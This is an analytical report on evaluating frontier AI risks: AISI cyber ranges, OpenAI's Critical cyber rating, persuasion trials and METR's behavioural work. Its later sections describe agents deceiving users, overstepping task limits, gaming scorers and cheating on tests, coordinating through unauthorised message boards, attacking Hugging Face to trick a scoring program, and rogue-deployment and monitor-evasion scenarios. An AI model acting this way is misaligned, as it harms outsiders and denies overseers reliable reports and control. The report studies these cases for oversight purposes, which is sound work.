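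AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78 per cent, twelve straight successes would have less than a 5 per cent chance. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, slightly more than the hourly rate METR paid developers in its first productivity trial. The models formed hypotheses about the systems they attacked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

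AISI also lists several ways the range was easier than a real target. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. A misconfigured router let the agents reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. One Windows protection was off, no security staff were watching, and the network was small, without cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

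The Zero Energy test came too late to serve as a warning. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A model solved it the first time AISI ran the test. OpenAI had already described GPT-6 Astra as dangerously capable three months before AISI published.

AISI's easier tests had shown the direction of progress but not its pace. No model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds a time horizon for cyber tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, which it had revised to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.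 AISI could not measure by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a tight limit on tokens. METR had encountered the same problem with its own tasks.

### OpenAI's first Critical rating

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for cyber ability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model is High if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level.

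OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

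The published evidence covers fewer systems than "many" in the first condition suggests. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although a rating that delays a release is unlikely to be marketing. AISI's later test provides some independent support on the second condition, since the agents in Zero Energy were given a goal and had to find their own way through a fairly well-protected network. Neither test included a competent human defender.

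OpenAI released Astra with extra safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. When the company tested attempts to trick its models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, but refusals alone would still not stop a patient attacker. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors suspicious accounts.

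These safeguards apply only while the developer controls the model. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. Anyone could then download them and remove the refusals.

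### Persuading people by text

Persuasion risks have been tested on far more people than biological or cyber risks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and two other universities, compared AI with people in almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI model or a person who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again.

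The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (interval 3.1 to 6.1).

A second experiment helps explain the difference. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. This suggests that AI won mainly by supplying more information, which would explain the result without any new way of manipulating people. In another experiment, which used real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers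 at raising donations for Save the Children.

The conversations and donations were real, but the participants had agreed to take part. Outside a study, most people can ignore a political message. If a campaign persuaded 2 per cent of voters to have such a conversation and changed the vote of one in twenty of them, it would change 0.1 per cent of all votes, which would matter only in a very close election. Fraud is a more immediate concern, because a criminal can write to a million people and needs only a few to answer.

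Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the dangers tracked under its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Persuasion also bears on METR's own concern because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, an AI system with its own goals could try to influence the people who audit it.

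### What METR's cyber tasks measure

Of the three dangers, METR's regular tests address only cyberattacks to any real extent. Its time-horizon tasks include cybersecurity, but METR scores them by how much work they take. If a flaw takes an expert two hours to find, an agent gets the same credit for finding it in a practice program as in a browser that a billion people use, although the browser flaw could lead to enormous damage.

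METR's June 2026 progress report came closer to assessing danger. METR found that agents inside AI companies could complete projects that take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, as in finding software flaws. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. One of the challenges was to hack METR's own infrastructure. An attacker needs stealth and strategy against an organisation with a good security team, and AISI's ranges didn't test them. But METR was studying whether agents could escape their developers' control, rather than how much harm a criminal could do with them.

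METR's general figures are also a poor guide to the level of cyber ability. The safety research firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks, with ten professional experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of roughly three hours on these tasks, with a budget of two million tokens. METR had put the same model at about 12 hours on its own tasks. The results agree better on the rate of growth. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, and AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024. METR's graph therefore gives some indication of how fast cyber ability is growing, but it doesn't show which attacks a model can carry out today.

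### The four dangers on the same criteria

The comparison below is partly a matter of judgement, especially the row on severity.

| | AI research | Biology | Cyberattack | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe outcome | People lose control of AI | A pandemic | Long failures of essential services | Widespread fraud or manipulated elections |
| Warning from tests | Perhaps some months | Early from written tests, late from trials | Very little from the hardest test | None, since the ability exists |
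| Measurement | Good for checkable work, poor for judgement | Poor without a laboratory | Good for undefended networks | Good for single conversations |
| Hazardous information | Methods that speed up other developers | Methods for making pathogens | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Little |
| Who tests | METR, Epoch AI, developers | Active Site, developers | AISI, Lyptus, developers | AISI and universities |

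Other risks rank above automated AI research on some criteria. The worst outcome of automating AI research may be the most severe, but it depends on the longest chain of assumptions, whereas no new theory is needed to explain how a pandemic or a long power cut would cause harm. Persuasion is easier to measure, because researchers can recruit thousands of people and ask them what they think. The clearest recent evidence of a dangerous ability comes from cyberattacks.

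Some kinds of hazardous information stay dangerous longer than others. A tester who finds a flaw in a browser can report it, and the danger falls once users install the fix. OpenAI was reporting two previously unknown flaws that Astra had used in one of its tests. But nobody can issue a fix for a published method of making a pathogen, which is a good reason to leave the most sensitive biological tests to a few organizations with secure laboratories.

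### Which thresholds came first

The developers' own policies give one way to date the dangers:

| Date | Danger | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Biology | Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold |
| July 2025 | Biology | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High |
| February 2026 | Cyberattack | OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time |
| July 2026 | AI research | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, as METR found later |
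| September 2026 | Cyberattack | OpenAI rated Astra Critical |
| November 2026 | AI research | Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet its threshold for acceleration |

This order partly reflects how the companies defined their thresholds. The biological thresholds came first because the companies acted on suspicion. The 2025 trial found no large advantage for novices. If the companies had set a lower threshold for AI research, that danger would have come earlier in the order. METR's estimates imply that research at Anthropic began to speed up around October 2025, before OpenAI treated any model as High in cyber, although METR thinks causes other than AI mattered a great deal at first.

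OpenAI's framework allows a fairer comparison because it uses the same two labels for different dangers. In its 2025 version, Critical for AI self-improvement means fully automated AI research. Early evidence from Epoch AI suggests that AI can't do this yet, but Astra has reached Critical for cyber. At the highest level, then, cyber danger arrived before automated research.

AI-assisted hacking has also begun to cause harm, while the harm that METR fears from automated research is still a forecast. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget identifies the last as the Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days. The reports don't establish how much AI contributed or which models the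 attackers used, and people have attacked government systems for decades without AI.

### Whether AI research is upstream of everything else

The best argument for METR's focus is that better AI research produces better models, which may be more capable at biology, cyberattack and persuasion all at once. A test that detects faster research would then give warning of all these dangers, including any that nobody has yet written a test for.

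Cyberattack is a useful test of this argument because AI already has the ability. Mythos Preview completed AISI's first range in April 2026, six months after Anthropic's progress began to speed up. If AI's contribution raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, as estimated earlier, those six months contained roughly ten months of progress. Without AI's help, the same ability would have arrived about four months later, and probably sooner than that, since METR thinks AI contributed less at the beginning. Faster research may therefore have brought the danger forward, but most of the progress that led to it was ordinary work by people. An evaluator who waited for signs of automated research before testing cyber ability would have tested too late.

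The pace of research also doesn't show which abilities models have gained. For instance, a company can't use the slope of a general index to decide whether to restrict a model's help with software flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, a difference that only a cyber test could have shown.

Rogue replication also depends on cyber ability, because an agent trying to copy its own weights out of a company has to get past the company's security. Zero Energy imitates a research company with a separate, protected research network, somewhat like the one where an AI developer would keep its models. A model could also do cyber damage without a criminal directing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. Someone worried mainly about losing control of AI would therefore need good cyber tests as well as good research tests.

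The upstream argument is strongest for abilities that models are still far from having. If no current model can help an expert design a new pathogen, the date when one can will depend heavily on the speed of research. The argument is weakest for abilities that models already have, because slowing research would no longer prevent them. Even if the leading companies stopped training new models, open-weight developers could keep catching up with them.

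### Capability and society's defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the emphasis on capability. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that risk depends largely on how people deploy AI and how well the rest of society can defend itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. The sender's purpose is clearer from the link or the bank details, so they expect email filters and banks to be better placed than the model's developer to stop the fraud. They apply similar reasoning to cyberattacks, where automatic tools for finding software flaws have long helped defenders as well as attackers.

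The NCSC's response to Zero Energy is consistent with much of this. Haigh advised organisations to take systems off the internet where possible, fix flaws within hours, watch for intruders and keep backups. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the necessary tools "already exist" and that only the urgency is new. The same model could be harmless to a company that follows this advice and ruinous to one that doesn't, but a capability test, including METR's, would give the model the same score in both cases.

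But if defences are decisive, the time they take to improve matters. A hospital that needs three years to replace an old computer system can't do it in the four to seven months before an open-weight model catches up. Haigh also told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. They could know that only because someone had tested what the models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. That seems right for hospitals but much less so for criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval or a reliable product.

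Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less well to automated AI research. A company that uses its own unreleased model for research has no customers to persuade, so the usual delays in adoption hardly apply, and no filter or patch protects the public from the result. The delays would return when the company tried to use the improved model in the outside world, so faster research need not transform the economy at the same speed. Even so, society has the fewest defences of its own against this danger, and their argument does not remove that reason for METR to test for it.

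### Dividing the work among evaluators

METR doesn't have to test for every risk, because other organizations already test for some of them. AISI publishes its cyber results as blog posts and technical reports, and the NCSC turns them into advice for companies. AISI is part of the government, so it can also call on people who defend real networks. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, would find that hard to match. Active Site published its laboratory trial, and developers announce their own threshold decisions.

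The organisations also overlap. AISI is one of METR's donors, and Luca Righetti of METR was one of the biology trial's two senior authors. Besides STREAM, METR lists its staff's work on AEF-1, a standard for the independence and access of outside evaluators. Such work lets METR contribute to other fields without running its own tests in them.

Biology is probably the weakest part of this division of labour. The trial with novices was the largest public one of its kind, but it needs repeating with newer models. AISI's coverage is also incomplete. It tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, though it plans to include other companies' models. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of the simulation will have separate starting points inside and outside the network, which should show whether the models can also get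 in without help.

Critics could answer that officials and the public pay attention to the best-known measure, so METR's choice of subject affects more than its own work. Lyptus copied METR's method and AISI compares its own doubling times with METR's, which is some evidence of this influence. If an official treated METR's time horizon as a general gauge of danger, a sudden jump in cyber ability could go unnoticed among many hours of ordinary programming, and a biological danger wouldn't appear at all.

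The events of late 2026 suggest that attention is less concentrated than that. Zero Energy received international press coverage, and the NCSC issued new advice on the day the results came out. A dramatic cyber result can reach policymakers without METR. Slower or less certain findings, such as a 1.4-fold gain among novices with a wide interval, are less likely to. METR can't fix that by itself, but it could publish a separate horizon for its cybersecurity tasks beside each overall figure, which would at least make the two harder to confuse.

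## Behaviour and other gaps within the chosen focus

Even if AI research is the right focus, a test of research ability doesn't show whether a model would do the research as instructed. An agent that can run a company's experiments could also report a failed experiment as a success or ignore the limits its users have set. This matters more as agents take over more of the research.

### What a capability score leaves out

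METR (2026) had ten business days in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. It mainly asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR said that it did not attempt in its summary to assess whether Opus 5.5 had "particular alignment properties", meaning whether the model's aims and conduct match what its developer intends.

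Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 cites outside testing to support the company's view of the model's research ability. For the risk from misaligned behaviour, it refers to Anthropic's own August risk report, which called the risk of catastrophe low. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of how the model would behave.

Behaviour can also distort the measurement of ability. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task prohibits. It thinks the instructions in the scaffold can also affect the cheating rate, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. METR's estimates of the model's time horizon differed so widely because of the cheating.

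### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had started to study behaviour more directly by then. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they used those models. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for detecting misaligned behaviour than the usual assessment of one model at its release.

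The main question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a set of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

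Much of the evidence about motive comes from real incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own capability tests and 24 in public documents, and companies reported the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both deceived people and knowingly exceeded the limits of its task. In five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if the companies had applied it.

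METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On this evidence, an agent's motive for starting a rogue deployment seems more likely to be getting through a difficult task than escaping.

The list doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs, because METR doesn't give the total number of runs from which the 44 incidents were drawn. METR also included only the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions from its own tests. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, which probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents.

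A controlled test can measure how often a model misbehaves, because the testers know how many runs they made. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the study also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. METR understandably put little weight on tests of this kind in the Frontier Risk Report, but real incidents alone can't show whether misbehaviour is becoming more common or companies are just reporting more of it.

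A METR researcher working inside Anthropic also tested the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled it with modest effort, though METR thought current models would find this very hard.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using about $400,000 worth of free model access.

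The investigation covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, whether the test itself contributed, what happened and in what order, whether the agents collaborated, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI provided more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. METR at first had only about 285 of these transcripts, and OpenAI supplied the rest after METR noted that the data were incomplete.

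METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before METR had finished, had described the goal as stealing the answers.

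Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. The agents also believed that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked another company partly to get around that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built such a check.

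This is the same pattern METR described in May, on a much larger scale. Agents that aim only for a passing score can still do serious harm to outsiders. The incident also shows that METR's reassurance about rogue deployments depends heavily on an active investigation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. The agents didn't need to evade a determined search during that week, because OpenAI was not yet looking for them.

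METR's finding on motive is less certain than its count of the agents. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. In one case the analysis played down a plainly deceptive act. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have detected them. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts as experiments.

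METR's report also doesn't explain why the models were willing to behave this way. In July, METR had called for investigations that trace serious misbehaviour to its causes. As The Decoder describes the proposal, outside researchers would run the models in similar situations, search the training data, and perhaps remove parts of it to see whether the behaviour changed. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. During its six days at OpenAI, METR heard that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the agreed scope didn't include whether this explained their behaviour. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained the internal model.

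METR was unusually open about its own incentives. It wrote that it did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after an incident, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

### Six researchers inside Anthropic

A longer arrangement began in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. According to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR's heavily redacted study of acceleration was a separate project that began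 well before this arrangement.

The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers in such work allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and that evaluators be able to disclose limits on their access and any redactions. Anthropic's terms meet some of these conditions, but the company still chooses its evaluators. Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to evaluators' independence.

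Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team is too small: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave important things unexamined. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of inspectors with decades of established practice behind them. He still prefers six people to none, and another security specialist in the Global Security Mag article called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

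METR's earlier study of Anthropic's acceleration took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, six people who each work 46 weeks a year could complete roughly ten such studies in a year. Krell is therefore right that they can't audit the whole company, but they could check many of its most important claims about risk, especially if they choose which claims to check.

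METR also can't provide teams of this size at every company. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and around 35 in 2026. Placing six people in each of the four companies from the Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people, about two-thirds of its staff. METR reported in June that it had hired more researchers, some from leading doctoral programmes.

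### Narrower terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of that pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

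METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. Still, METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine versions of the model from different stages of training. This could help show whether training rewards the behaviour that led to the attack, a question the Hugging Face investigation left open.

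Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Behaviour at OpenAI is therefore getting more outside attention than METR's small team could give it, although each group will see only part of it.

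### Developers and models outside these arrangements

The Frontier Risk Report covers four companies, all of which volunteered. It doesn't include Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer, although Amazon took part in METR's pilot work on risk assessment and METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens. A company that refuses access may have more to hide than one that agrees, so the results for these four can't be assumed to hold for the rest. According to UA.News, xAI and Nvidia have joined the other large American developers in a White House agreement on independent evaluations, which may lead to wider coverage.

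Outsiders can at least test open-weight models without permission. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) includes tests of two of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Together with AISI's cyber tests, these cover the abilities of open-weight models fairly well, but the models' behaviour is harder to assess. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so a test of how the original behaves may not apply to the version someone uses. No company can see what all the copies are doing or shut them down, and METR's reassuring conclusion about rogue deployments depended on a company being able to do both.

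### Physical and organisational work

Lee points out that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and require dealing with people or the outside world, while most benchmark tasks are self-contained. An AI company has to agree on priorities, negotiate for chips, and get data centres built and powered. If agents can't do this work, that could slow the economic loop in which revenue from better AI pays for more computing power.

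METR has touched on physical and organisational work but hasn't measured either in detail. One of the eight open-ended challenges behind the Frontier Risk Report was to work out how to mimic sunlight, which requires some physical knowledge but is far from building anything. METR has also published a research note on simulating work with models that can do 200-hour tasks. The best evidence on everyday organisational work is probably OpenAI's record of its own agents, which includes communication and monitoring training runs. METR's time horizon is weak evidence of either physical or organisational ability, and a company could have agents that write nearly all its code but still need people to run everything around it.

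### Agents that work together

In METR's original time-horizon tasks and in RE-Bench, each agent works alone. But at Hugging Face, METR found that agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

Agents can be far more likely to solve a problem if they share their progress. Suppose a problem has five steps and an agent has a one in ten chance of solving each. One agent working alone would solve all five about once in 100,000 attempts, so 700 separate attempts would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of including a full solution. If 700 agents share every step that any of them solves, success is almost certain. Based on a test of single agents, this problem would seem far out of reach.

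METR's investigation describes one group of agents in detail, but others can't repeat it as a test on each new model. OpenAI researchers told METR that their models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, and other companies' agents have done so too. METR could measure the effect of working in groups by giving the same hard tasks and the same total budget to one agent and to groups of different sizes. It would need to record what the groups did as well as whether they succeeded.

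### The speed of safety research

Chan and colleagues also found little data on whether safety research is speeding up as much as capability research. Newsroom America reported that models failed to design useful evaluations in METR's November tests, which is relevant because designing evaluations is a kind of safety work. But testing whether models can do this work alone doesn't measure how much they help the people who do it.

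The Hugging Face investigation offers a more direct example. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need about 65 years of full-time work to finish them all. METR wrote that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time it had. AI therefore greatly sped up this piece of safety research, although AI agents had also produced the large volume of material that made the research so slow.

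The quality of the help was much less impressive. One of METR's analysis agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also couldn't fully check the agents' work, so some of the time they saved may have come with mistakes nobody has found.

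METR could measure this trade-off with the method it used to compare Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. It could give people a large set of agent transcripts with planted incidents, instead of a training program to speed up, and randomly assign each person an older or a newer model. METR would know where the incidents were, so it could count how many each person missed and time the search.
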